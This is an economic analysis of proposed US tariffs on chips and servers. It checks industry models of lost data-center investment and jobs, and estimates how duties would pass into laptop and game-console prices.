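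### What the technology groups asked for

In the broadest warning, 19 trade associations wrote to Lutnick and Greer on May 21, 2026, that tariffs on servers and server racks would make digital infrastructure more expensive and slow its construction. The Consumer Technology Association published the letter (CTA 2026), and the other signatories include CCIA, the National Retail Federation and groups for carmakers and video game publishers.

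They first asked for no tariffs on chips or on products that contain them. If the administration went ahead, they wanted it to exempt products with few chips, avoid charging two tariffs on the same import, and refund the duty on some goods. They also wanted it to let large American chip buyers, and companies that invest in the United States using products such as servers, earn relief alongside chipmakers.

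The letter mostly covers consumer products and contains no explicit request for the data-center exemption. CCIA requested that exemption in June and again in October, along with the Section 301 exemption that USTR's November proposal largely grants.

The Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports that Jonathan McHale, CCIA's head of digital policy, compared the data-center boom to the transcontinental railroad and said that less predictability, as well as higher costs, makes such investments harder to justify. A company that doesn't know whether it will owe a 25% tariff on its servers next year may wait to order them, so the August plan could delay some projects even if Trump never signs it. It could also speed up others if builders import servers early to avoid the tariff.

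ITIF also wants the administration to remove the January tariff and rely instead on the tax credit for chip factories, which it would extend through 2030 and widen to cover chip research and design. If the tariffs stay, ITIF wants Congress to require annual reviews and an automatic end date for future tariffs, and to let companies that build AI infrastructure qualify for relief.

These groups all argue that a tariff makes servers more expensive and that builders, who pay most of the increase, build less or build abroad. The United States then loses output and jobs, they say, and American AI companies lose computing power and part of their lead over China.

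Each premise could be true without the next. A builder could pay more for hardware and still build as many data centers. If an American company moved a planned data center to Canada, the United States would lose the construction jobs, but the company would still have the computing power.

### CCIA's June model

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes a 25% tariff on chips and servers with no exemption for data centers. It starts from a McKinsey projection of $2.7 trillion in US data-center spending from 2025 to 2030 and leaves out one of those six years.

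| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost of a data center | 78% × 80% × 25% | 15.6% |
| Planned spending, 2026–2030 | $2.7 trillion × 5/6 | $2.25 trillion |
| Duty if builders changed nothing | $2.25 trillion × 15.6% | $351 billion |
| Spending canceled, delayed or moved | $2.25 trillion × 20% | $450 billion |
| Lost output per year | $450 billion ÷ 5 | $90 billion, or 0.29% of GDP |
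| Rise in unemployment | 0.29% × 0.5 | 0.14 percentage points |
| Jobs at risk | 0.14% of 170 million workers, before rounding | 243,000 |

The 78% is the share of data-center spending that goes to servers, networking and storage, and the 80% is the imported share of that equipment. The 0.5 comes from Okun's law, an observed pattern in which unemployment rises by about half a percentage point when output falls 1% below its potential. The result is a total of 243,000 fewer jobs for as long as output stays down, not an additional loss each year.

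The 15.6% is the most robust part of the model, though Stan singles out the 80% as the assumption that matters most. A McKinsey breakdown that CSIS cites puts the equipment share at only 65.5%, but CCIA also notes that the United States imports more than 95% of its servers. Replacing CCIA's two figures with 65.5% and 95% still gives 15.6%.

The 20% is much less certain. CCIA reached it by dividing builders into three groups and assuming a different reaction from each.

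| Builder | Share of spending | Part affected | Share of all spending lost | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% | $135 billion |
| Developers and AI cloud companies | 30% | 40% | 12% | $270 billion |
| Other companies, including shared data centers | 10% | 20% | 2% | $45 billion |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | $450 billion |

CCIA expects hyperscalers to slow the later phases of their plans but rarely to stop a project underway. The second group, which includes CoreWeave and Crusoe, borrows heavily and is less able to absorb higher costs. It accounts for 60% of the predicted loss but only 30% of the spending.

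CCIA also gives three milder cases. It doesn't state the affected share for the last two, but its dollar losses imply the figures below.

| Tariff | Added cost | Spending affected | Annual loss | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, servers included | 15.6% | 20% | $90 billion | 243,000 |
| 10%, servers included | 6.2% | 10% | $45 billion | 122,000 |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | 8% | $36 billion | 98,000 |
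| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | about 4% | $16 billion | 43,000 |

These cases fit poorly with CCIA's explanation that projects become unworkable once their returns fall too low. If that were the reason, a small tariff should do very little harm. Yet each percentage point of added cost stops more planned building in the mildest case (almost 1.9%) than under the full tariff (about 1.3%).

### Would 40% of developers' projects fail?

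CCIA supports the 40% figure mainly by arguing that a 15.6% cost increase would wipe out nearly all of the 11% to 19% annual return that investors in these projects typically expect. The argument is about right for a project with a lot of debt and equipment that wears out quickly, even though it compares a one-time cost with an annual return.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data center that will earn money for five years. It borrows $7 billion at 8% and raises the other $3 billion from investors who expect 15% a year. Income of about $2.65 billion a year would repay the loan and give the investors that return. The tariff then raises the cost to $11.56 billion. If the lender still covers 70% and income stays the same, the investors put in $3.47 billion and get back only $3.1 billion over the five years, so they would do better not to build.

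The fall in returns depends on the assumption that the developer's income stays the same. The developer could restore the original returns by charging customers about $410 million more a year, an increase of 15.6%. Many customers might accept that during a shortage of computing power, but a developer that has already signed a long fixed-price contract could not charge more.

Some developers would also avoid much of the duty. Vantage, which is on CCIA's list, mainly leases out buildings with power and cooling, and its tenants usually bring their own servers. A tariff on those servers would fall on the tenants, many of which are hyperscalers.

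The only failed project CCIA mentions is a 600-megawatt part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture, in Abilene, Texas. CCIA says it was cancelled in March 2026 amid financing strain. No wider chip tariff existed then, so the case shows that money problems can stop a large project but is little help in estimating how many projects a tariff would stop.

CCIA's 10% figure for hyperscalers may be too low. If costs rose by 15.6%, a company with a fixed budget could build 13.5% less, so CCIA is assuming that hyperscalers would spend slightly more than they had planned. It expects this partly because they pay from the cash their businesses generate, but by Epoch AI's figures, that cash may no longer cover their spending. Every additional 10% of hyperscaler spending affected would add $27 billion a year to CCIA's estimate of the loss.

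Halving all three affected shares would cut the loss to $45 billion a year, while doubling only the hyperscalers' share would raise it to $117 billion. CCIA has published nothing that rules out either result.

The model also counts a project as a complete loss if it is delayed past 2030. A campus that opens in 2031 instead of 2030 would still employ builders and run AI models, only a year later. On the other hand, CCIA's estimate covers only the original construction, and the operator would owe duty again on each imported replacement as servers wear out.

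### Can buyers pay the whole duty and also buy much less?

CCIA assumes that suppliers would pass nearly all of the tariff on to buyers, because a few suppliers dominate the market and there are no American alternatives. Builders therefore could not switch to another supplier, but they could buy fewer servers, as CCIA predicts they would. Losing a fifth of American orders would push Nvidia and the memory makers to absorb part of the tariff.

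Full pass-through and a large drop in orders are more likely to occur together over several years, when suppliers can adjust output. During a shortage, the estimate for one of them is probably too high. If buyers paid only half of the duty, data-center costs would rise by 7.8%, a little more than in CCIA's 10% tariff scenario. The annual loss would be roughly $50 billion.

ITIF's argument has a similar tension. ITIF says American firms will have to keep importing chips "regardless of the tariff", which makes higher costs certain but a steep fall in purchases less likely. In a shorter 2026 article, it more carefully predicts that a broad tariff would either curtail future construction or drastically raise its cost.

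### From lost investment to lost output

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so it excludes imports. When a builder cancels a $300,000 server from Taiwan, American investment and imports both fall by $300,000, which leaves GDP unchanged. Imported equipment makes up 62% of data-center spending by CCIA's figures (78% × 80%), so about 38 cents of each lost dollar would have gone directly to American production.

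CCIA anticipates this objection and puts the direct American share at 65 cents of each dollar spent, after adding back the income that companies such as Nvidia earn from designing chips made abroad. It then multiplies by 1.7 to include lost business at suppliers and where workers spend their wages. That gives about $1.10 of lost GDP for each dollar of canceled spending, which CCIA rounds down to $1.

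Adding back Nvidia's income is reasonable in principle, since its profit is largely American income wherever TSMC makes the chip. But Nvidia loses that income only if it sells fewer processors. It is still paid if a developer moves its project from Ohio to Ireland, or if another customer buys the processors. Without Nvidia's income, CCIA's $90 billion falls to about $57.5 billion.

The multiplier of 1.7 assumes that the workers and suppliers would not find much other business. That is doubtful for electricians, because many other projects could hire them. Without the multiplier or Nvidia's income, the loss is about $34 billion a year. For the assumed amount of canceled spending, the true loss is probably between $34 billion and $90 billion a year, and closer to $90 billion if the processors go unsold.

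CCIA's most striking statistic is the economist Jason Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That calculation counts investment without subtracting imported equipment. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* that Furman has since found the AI boom kept the US trade deficit from narrowing in 2026. Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed similarly estimated that the 2025 goods deficit would have been $194 billion smaller if trade in AI products had grown only as fast as other trade.

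CCIA's $90 billion figure does not include the duty that builders would pay to the Treasury, so CCIA is right not to subtract the tariff revenue from it. If builders went ahead with the remaining $1.8 trillion of spending, they would pay about $281 billion in duty over five years, or $56 billion a year. Congress could use that money to cut other taxes, which might replace some of the lost jobs, but CCIA's model leaves out that possibility.

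### Why the estimate doubled in October

CCIA updated the model on October 23 and now estimates that $900 billion of planned investment and 474,000 jobs are at risk, and that the country would lose about $180 billion a year, or 0.56% of GDP. Its estimate of the added cost of a data center is still 15.6%.

CCIA attributes the new totals to a larger spending base, a later five-year window (2027 to 2031) and current figures for GDP and the labor force. It mentions no change in how builders would react. If the affected share is still 20%, the spending base rose from $2.25 trillion to $4.5 trillion, which accounts for all of the doubling in the dollar total. The jobs total rose slightly less, by 95%, because the economy had also grown.

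Some of the increase in the base comes from moving the five-year window forward a year. If data-center spending grows by 15% a year, replacing 2026 with 2031 raises the five-year total by 15% even if no company changes its plans. The rest of the increase presumably reflects higher forecasts.

The October figures therefore give no new reason to think a tariff would stop a larger share of the planned building. They do show how quickly the plans can grow. Even after a 20% cut, the October base would be $3.6 trillion of spending, 60% more than the full June base.

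### Fewer Mexican servers at higher prices

In its October update, CCIA also uses US trade data to argue that servers are already getting too expensive. From 2019 to 2025, the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9%, but their average value rose 3.5-fold. Both trends continued in 2026. CCIA warns that responding to higher prices with a tariff could lead to a price spiral.

A higher value per unit may reflect larger or faster machines rather than a higher price for the same machine. The trade figures count an office computer's processing unit and a large AI server as one machine each. Newer AI processors also do more work. Nvidia's B200, for example, is more than twice as fast as the H200 by the measure in the January tariff. If a server costs two and a half times as much as an older one and does four times the work, computing has become cheaper. CCIA's figures don't measure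 how much computing each machine provides, so they don't show how much of the increase came from higher prices and how much from better machines.

What Mexican factories charge also accounts for little of the high values. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). In the Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity*, executives at an AI server company in Mexico say that, of its more than 2,000 suppliers, the only Mexican ones provide packaging, transport and services. Most of a server's value is in parts from Asia, but a US tariff on the finished server would apply to its full value.

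The Mexican data are also weak evidence of a coming slowdown. American buyers were willing to pay far more per machine, but they usually got a better machine, whereas a tariff would raise the price of the same machine.

Memory is a closer comparison, because builders are paying much more for each gigabyte. Bernstein expects the price of the fast memory in AI systems to rise from $17 to $53 per gigabyte. If the price of all the memory in its one-gigawatt data center rose by the same proportion, the total cost would increase by about 11%, two-thirds of the increase under CCIA's tariff. Yet forecasts of data-center spending have gone up, which suggests builders can tolerate a large cost increase when they expect strong demand. This does not prove they would tolerate a tariff equally well, because the AI boom itself is driving up memory prices and competitors in other countries pay those prices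 too.

### The ITIF model

ITIF's 2026 model covers a different tariff. It applies 25% to the $48.1 billion of loose chips that the United States imported in 2025, for use in any industry, and leaves out servers and other finished products. It works as follows:

- The average tariff on chips rises from 2.4% to 25%, which raises prices by 22.6%.
- Each 1% rise in price reduces purchases by 1.15%, so purchases fall by 26%, or $12.5 billion.
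- That is 3.2% of the country's stock of information and communications equipment, which ITIF puts at $396 billion.
- Each 1% fall in the stock reduces GDP by 0.06%, so GDP falls by 0.19%, or about $58 billion, in the first year.

ITIF estimates the cumulative loss over 10 years at $1.6 trillion, or $4,825 per person. A 10% tariff would cost $497 billion over the same period.

The first-year result implies that each dollar of chips Americans don't buy costs the economy more than $4.60 within a year, which is hard to believe. The likely cause is that $396 billion is too low a figure for the national stock of information equipment. ITIF calculated it as 22% of the equipment owned by manufacturers in 2022, but the 0.06% rule applies to all of a country's information equipment, including computers in offices, banks and data centers. ITIF says investment by the five largest hyperscalers is on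 track to reach $1 trillion by 2027. If the national stock were $2 trillion, the same fall in chip purchases would cost about $11.5 billion in the first year instead of $58 billion.

ITIF also reports that the equipment stock would shrink by 13.8% in the first year of the tariff. This result can be reproduced by starting with a stock of $396 billion, subtracting 22.8% for wear and obsolescence, and adding the $35.6 billion of chips that companies would still import. The same method gives a fall of 10.7% with no tariff, so most of the predicted shrinkage comes from treating imported loose chips as the country's only new equipment, rather than from the tariff.

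The most useful part of the model for judging CCIA's model is its elasticity of 1.15, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At that elasticity, a 15.6% cost increase would reduce building by 18%. A study ITIF cites found a higher elasticity of 1.3, which would imply a 20% reduction. Both results are close to CCIA's overall figure. But the two elasticities describe demand for information technology in general, and a builder with customers waiting for AI computing may respond much less to price.

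An earlier version of the model did count tariff revenue. ITIF (2025) estimated that a 25% chip tariff would reduce income and consumption tax revenue by more than the tariff raised, leaving the government over $165 billion worse off by the tenth year. That result depends on a similarly large loss of economic growth. If the estimate of lost growth is too high, the government would lose less and might even gain revenue.

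### Power, memory and money

CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delays because of strained infrastructure supply chains. CCIA uses this to show how fragile the building plans are, but the delays could also mean that a tariff would have less effect. If a site must wait two years for a transformer or a grid connection, more expensive servers won't delay its opening further unless the owner cancels it.

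Scarce power also makes a finished site too valuable to leave empty. If a one-gigawatt data center earns $40 billion a year, as Nvidia's Huang says, the $7.8 billion duty calculated earlier equals about 10 weeks of revenue. Huang has an interest in making his products look profitable, but even at half that revenue, an owner with power already connected would probably pay the duty rather than wait a year for a better price.

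A chip shortage would also limit a tariff's effect on building. Suppose suppliers can deliver enough hardware for 10 gigawatts of American data centers this year, while builders want enough for 13. If a tariff reduces demand by 20%, builders still want enough for 10.4 gigawatts, and suppliers still sell everything they can make. The tariff would slow building only if suppliers sent more of the hardware to other countries, or once production caught up with demand.

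Memory supply could take years to catch up with demand. SEMI, a chip industry group whose members include Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, told the Treasury secretary in a July 1 letter that it expected memory capacity to grow by about 19% a year, less than AI demand requires. This account of the letter comes from Inshe TV, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a Bloomberg report. SEMI was arguing against government intervention in the market, and its members benefit from high memory prices.

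Other industries would gain something if data-center building slowed. TIA's *Industry Coalition Letter on Memory Shortage* describes a joint warning to Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that AI data centers are taking so much memory that prices are rising and supplies are at risk across American manufacturing. If data centers bought less, carmakers and electronics companies could buy more, though a broad tariff would also tax many of the chips they import. Neither CCIA nor ITIF includes the benefit to these industries.

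Of the limits on building data centers, a shortage of money is the most likely to worsen a tariff's effect. A company short of power can pay the duty while it waits for electricity, but a company that has reached its borrowing limit has to build less. CCIA is therefore probably right that indebted developers would cut back more than hyperscalers, even if its 40% estimate is too high.

Overall spending has so far kept rising despite higher hardware prices. US goods imports reached a record $365.3 billion in October 2026, Osmonbekov reports, and capital goods, which include computers and chips, made up 64% of the month's increase. Some of that could be early buying by companies that expected a tariff. Marco Förster of the trade advisory firm Stratburg told Fortune that the country is importing equipment it needs for data centers and "no tariff can change that in the short run". If he is right,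 a tariff would at first raise costs much more than it slowed building.

Hyperscalers are increasing their budgets because they expect more revenue from AI, so the increases are limited evidence of how they respond to prices. It is unknown how much they would cut spending if servers cost 16% more and expected revenue stayed the same. The tariff could also slow construction more later, if investors became less optimistic and projects were already close to losing money.

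### Would the United States lose its lead over China?

CCIA and ITIF both warn that a tariff would help China. ITIF argues that costlier data centers would slow model training at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while China continues to subsidize its own AI and chip companies. Neither group estimates how much of its lead the US would lose.

If American AI computing capacity doubled every year, a 20% shortfall would put it about four months behind schedule. If it grew by only 22% a year, the rate ITIF cites for worldwide data-center demand, the delay would be about 13 months. These rough estimates are probably too high, because CCIA's 20% applies to new spending, not to existing data centers.

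The effect would be smaller still if American companies moved projects abroad and kept using the computing power themselves. CCIA names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as alternatives. The Gulf has become harder to use since CCIA published that list. Under an export rule that took effect on November 19, advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

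The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that rents more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. So China's access to chips depends heavily on decisions unrelated to the tariff. Stan notes that China has drafted a $295 billion data-center plan that excludes Nvidia's chips. How much AI computing that money buys will depend on how good Chinese chips become.

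Trump's advisers could reply that the US lead in AI is worth little if a blockade of Taiwan could cut off the chips it depends on. CCIA would let construction go ahead now and count on data centers needing replacement chips later, which would give American fabs a steady market. But operators would buy those replacements from Taiwan too, unless American fabs had closed the cost gap or the government still gave operators a reason to buy at home.

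## What the tariff would mean for buyers of laptops and game consoles

If a 25% chip tariff applied to a device's full customs value and sellers raised prices by exactly the amount of the tariff, a $900 laptop would cost about $1,050 and a $500 game console about $600. The console price is harder to predict because console makers earn little or nothing on the machines and make their money on games, and because consoles could also face a second new tariff from which most computers are exempt.

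### Where the machines come from

Vietnam overtook China in 2025 as the largest supplier of laptops and game consoles to the United States, according to AllMind's *China’s Pivot to Vietnam Blows Hole in Trump’s Made-in-USA Plan*.

| Shipped to the US from | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 74 million devices, $32.6 billion | 23 million devices, $8.6 billion |
| Vietnam | 22 million devices, $13.4 billion | 56 million devices, $29.8 billion |

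The Vietnamese devices averaged about $530 each in 2025. That average includes tablets, which tend to be cheaper, so the $600 customs value assumed for a laptop in earlier examples is realistic. A 25% duty on everything in the 2025 column would have come to $9.6 billion.

All three big console makers have consoles made in Vietnam. Hosiden assembles Nintendo's Switch 2 there, Goertek and Pegatron make Sony's PlayStation 5 (PS5), and Pegatron also makes Microsoft's Xbox, according to SlashGear's *Where Are Nintendo Switches Built?*. Sony also builds some PS5s elsewhere, including in Japan. Wccftech's *Another Xbox Consoles Price Increase May Be Averted*, citing Reuters, reports plans for more capacity in Vietnam: a Foxconn subsidiary sought permission to make up to 4.8 million Xbox devices a year, and China's Luxshare planned to make up to 4.5 million consoles a year for brands it did not name.

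Much of this work is final assembly. One Foxconn company in Vietnam had $8.6 billion of exports and $7.9 billion of imports, according to AllMind, so it added at most about 8% of the value locally. Companies moved assembly out of China quickly and could move it again if the August plan set a lower rate for another country.

### Little profit on the console itself

Microsoft says that consoles, unlike phones and computers, typically sell for less than they cost to make (Xbox (2026)). It said this while announcing a price increase, so it had a reason to stress its costs, but the business model is old. The company accepts a poor return on the console and earns its profit from games and subscriptions.

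Nintendo tries to avoid selling at a loss. But its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, has argued that holding the price down can pay off if more people buy the console and then buy games, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo president says increasing memory costs won’t affect Switch 2 price*. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Nintendo’s Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* described the Switch 2's margins as "razor-thin".

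A console maker therefore has a better reason than a laptop maker to absorb a tariff, and less hardware profit to absorb it with.

### The price increases of 2026

Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo all raised their US console prices in 2026, before any wider chip tariff. The table uses Sony's notice (PlayStation, 2026), Game File (2026), Gematsu's *Xbox Series global price increase announced* (2026) and HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch 2 Price Hike Confirmed* (2026). Prices are rounded to the nearest dollar.

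| Console | Old price | New price | Increase | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 | $550 | $650 | 18% | April 2 |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $400 | $500 | 25% | August 1 |
| Xbox Series X | $650 | $800 | 23% | August 1 |
| Switch 2 | $450 | $500 | 11% | September 1 |

TrendForce reports that average PC prices rose by more than 20% in the first half of the year because of memory and other component costs. Microsoft's new Surface laptops cost $500 to $600 more than the models they replace, according to *Prices Rocket Up On Xboxes, MacBooks, iPads And More* (2026), an Engadget article reposted by Guthrie County.

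The memory shortage was probably the main cause, though only Microsoft clearly blamed it. Microsoft said its storage and memory prices had risen more than 2.5-fold and that it expected them to double again by the fall of 2027. Sony cited only "continued pressures in the global economic landscape". GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M* (2026) reports that Furukawa cited memory alongside exchange rates and oil prices, and said Nintendo had passed on only part of its higher costs to buyers.

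US tariffs are a poor explanation for most of the increases. Prices also rose in countries that don't charge them. The Switch 2 went up 20% in Japan and 11% in the United States. Sony's $100 increase took effect six weeks after the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. By then the duty on a console from Vietnam had fallen from 20% to at most 10%.

Nintendo expects memory, other components and tariffs to add about ¥100 billion to its costs in the year ending March 2027 (*Financial Results Explanatory Material*, 2026). Supply Chain Dive mistakenly reports this as a first-quarter loss. Nintendo doesn't give separate figures for memory and tariffs. The total is about $36 for each of the 18.5 million consoles it plans to sell, at its assumed exchange rate, compared with the $100 duty in the earlier example.

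The memory shortage may not be over when a tariff takes effect. TrendForce cites a Korean report that significant new memory supply is unlikely before 2028. *No, Nintendo Did Not Rule Out Future Switch 2 Price Hikes* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nintendo has no plans for another price increase for now but could reconsider if the shortage worsens. Costlier memory would also increase the duty. If it raised a console's customs value from $400 to $440, a 25% duty would rise from $100 to $110.

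### From the duty to the shop price

The table below uses the laptop and console from the earlier example, with customs values of $600 and $400. It assumes they sell for $900 and $500 without the tariff.

| Product and type of duty | Duty at 25% | Price, no pass-through | Price, half | Price, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, full value | $150 | $900 | $975 | $1,050 |
| Laptop, chip content only | $60 | $900 | $930 | $960 |
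| Console, full value | $100 | $500 | $550 | $600 |
| Console, chip content only | $30 | $500 | $515 | $530 |

Prices could rise by more than the duty. The retailer in this example sells the laptop for one and a half times its import price. If it applied the same markup to its cost including the duty, the laptop would sell for $1,125, a pass-through of 150%. Competition makes that less likely for a popular model whose price buyers can easily compare across shops.

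Absorbing the whole tariff instead of raising prices would be very expensive for a console maker. Nintendo expects to sell 16.5 million Switch 2s this fiscal year, and the Americas provide 42% of its sales. If 6 million of those consoles go to the United States, absorbing $100 on each would cost Nintendo $600 million a year, about a quarter of its forecast company-wide operating profit.

Raising the price also risks losing console sales, and with them game sales. Sony's revenue from consoles and other gaming hardware fell 9.8% in the April–June quarter, the first after its price increase, according to Game World Observer, although demand for a console as old as the PS5 would probably have weakened anyway.

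### Who paid the 2025 tariffs?

The emergency tariffs of 2025 are the closest precedent for consoles. Nintendo recorded about $300 million in refunds after the Supreme Court ruling and said it had mostly absorbed those tariffs rather than passing them on to buyers. Sony expected ¥80 billion ($508 million) in refunds, most of it for its games division, Game File reports. A refund shows how much duty a company paid, but the company may already have recovered the money from its customers.

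Customers of both companies have sued on those grounds. The case against Sony alleges a "double recovery windfall" from higher prices and refunds, according to Fortune (2026). Nintendo has asked the court to dismiss the case against it, arguing that consumers have no legal right to the refunds. Nintendo's statement about who bore the tariffs helps its defense, but it is in some tension with Furukawa's earlier statement that company policy was to pass tariffs on to prices "as much as possible" (TechRadar, 2026).

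The price changes allow a rough check. 3DTested's *Nintendo sues the US government over tariffs* lists Nintendo's 2025 increases and links the August ones to a 20% tariff on Vietnamese goods. The estimates below assume that each console came from Vietnam and had a customs value of 80% of its shop price, as in the example above.

| Console | Price before | Estimated duty at 20% | Price increase in 2025 | Implied pass-through |
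|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Switch | $300 | $48 | $40 | 83% |
| Switch OLED | $350 | $56 | $50 | 89% |
| PS5 | $500 | $80 | $50 | 63% |
| Switch 2 | $450 | $72 | none | 0% |

Nintendo seems to have avoided raising the price of its new console, which it needed people to adopt, and charged more for the old ones. It also added $5 to the price of some Switch 2 controllers. The true figures could be lower for the first three consoles, because the companies may have had other reasons to raise prices. For the Switch 2, the true figure could be above zero, because Nintendo may have allowed for a tariff when it set the US launch price.

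TechSpot's *New US tariffs threaten to make PCs, game consoles, and data centers* says customers largely paid for the 2025 tariffs, but it offers no measurement. The evidence for consoles is consistent with buyers paying anywhere from almost none to almost all of the duty. A reasonable middle guess is that they would pay half, or $50 on a $500 console. Their share could easily be higher this time, because memory costs have already used up some of the profit that absorbed the last tariff.

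There is less evidence about laptops because the reciprocal tariffs did not cover computers. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese report that PC makers would probably pass a new tariff on to buyers. That seems right for cheaper models, since their makers have no game sales to offset the tariff.

### Industry estimates

Neither the Consumer Technology Association nor the games industry appears to have published an estimate of the August plan's effect on shop prices. The available forecasts date from 2025 and assume much higher tariffs. That April, Bloomberg Intelligence predicted that the Switch 2's price would rise 30% under a US tariff of 80% to 90%, according to Fortune (2025).

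The tariff on Vietnam ended up at 20% and the price did not change, so that forecast was never tested. It implied that Nintendo would absorb more than half of the duty. On a $450 console with a customs value of $360, an 85% duty is $306, while a 30% price increase is $135, or 44% of the duty. If buyers paid the same share of a 25% tariff, the price of a $500 console would rise by about $44.

### Consoles and the second tariff

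Customs classifies consoles with toys and games, separately from computers, so an exemption for computers can easily miss them. In April 2025, the list of exempt electronics left out the code for consoles, 9504.50 (Khan, 2025, *Trump's latest China tariff exceptions do not include video game consoles*). USTR's November 2026 proposal under Section 301 would also exempt computers from most countries, but not consoles.

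The proposed rate of up to 35% for Vietnam would add at most 22.5 percentage points to existing duties, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). A 35% duty on a $400 console would be $140, or $80 if Vietnam reached a trade agreement and received the 20% rate.

| Tariffs on a $400 console from Vietnam | Total duty | Shop price with full pass-through |
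|---|---|---|
| 25% chip tariff only | $100 | $600 |
| 35% Section 301 duty only | $140 | $640 |
| Both | $240 | $740 |

Adding consoles to the chip tariff could therefore make them cheaper than leaving them out would, if the Section 301 exemption for goods already under Section 232 extended to them. The importer would then owe $100 instead of $140.

### Would "build here" help a console maker?

The administration does not appear to have directly addressed the concern about consumer prices. The White House responded to Politico's report by talking about bringing manufacturing back, and TechSpot says officials now believe broad duties are necessary for that. Officials could point to Nintendo's statement as evidence that a foreign company, not American shoppers, bore most of the cost of a tariff. Lutnick has said publicly that companies can avoid the tariff by building in the United States.

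Any quota for the chips in game consoles would belong to the chipmakers, so it would be of little use to console makers. AMD designs the main processors for the PlayStation and Xbox, Nvidia designs the Switch's, and TSMC makes them, according to PolicyRisk's *Video game consoles & games*. The memory comes from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Nintendo could benefit only if the rules let a chipmaker transfer its quota and the exemption still applied after a factory in Vietnam had put the chip into a console.

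Even then, the saving could be small. Suppose the $400 console contains $120 of chips, including a $60 processor covered by TSMC's quota. If customs subtracted the processor from the taxable value, a 25% duty would be $85 instead of $100. Exempting every chip would still leave a $70 duty on the rest of the console, including the screen, case, battery and assembly. Exempting the processor would make a larger proportional difference if the duty applied only to the value of the chips, halving it from $30 to $15.

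TSMC might also gain more by using its quota for AI processors. At the same tariff rate, exempting one $30,000 AI processor saves as much duty as exempting 500 of these console processors. If the quota counted individual chips and TSMC could choose which customers received the exemptions, AI customers could easily outbid Nintendo and Sony.

Some laptop makers could do better, because Intel already makes many of its processors in the United States. But Intel might get little credit for its existing fabs under a quota based only on new capacity.
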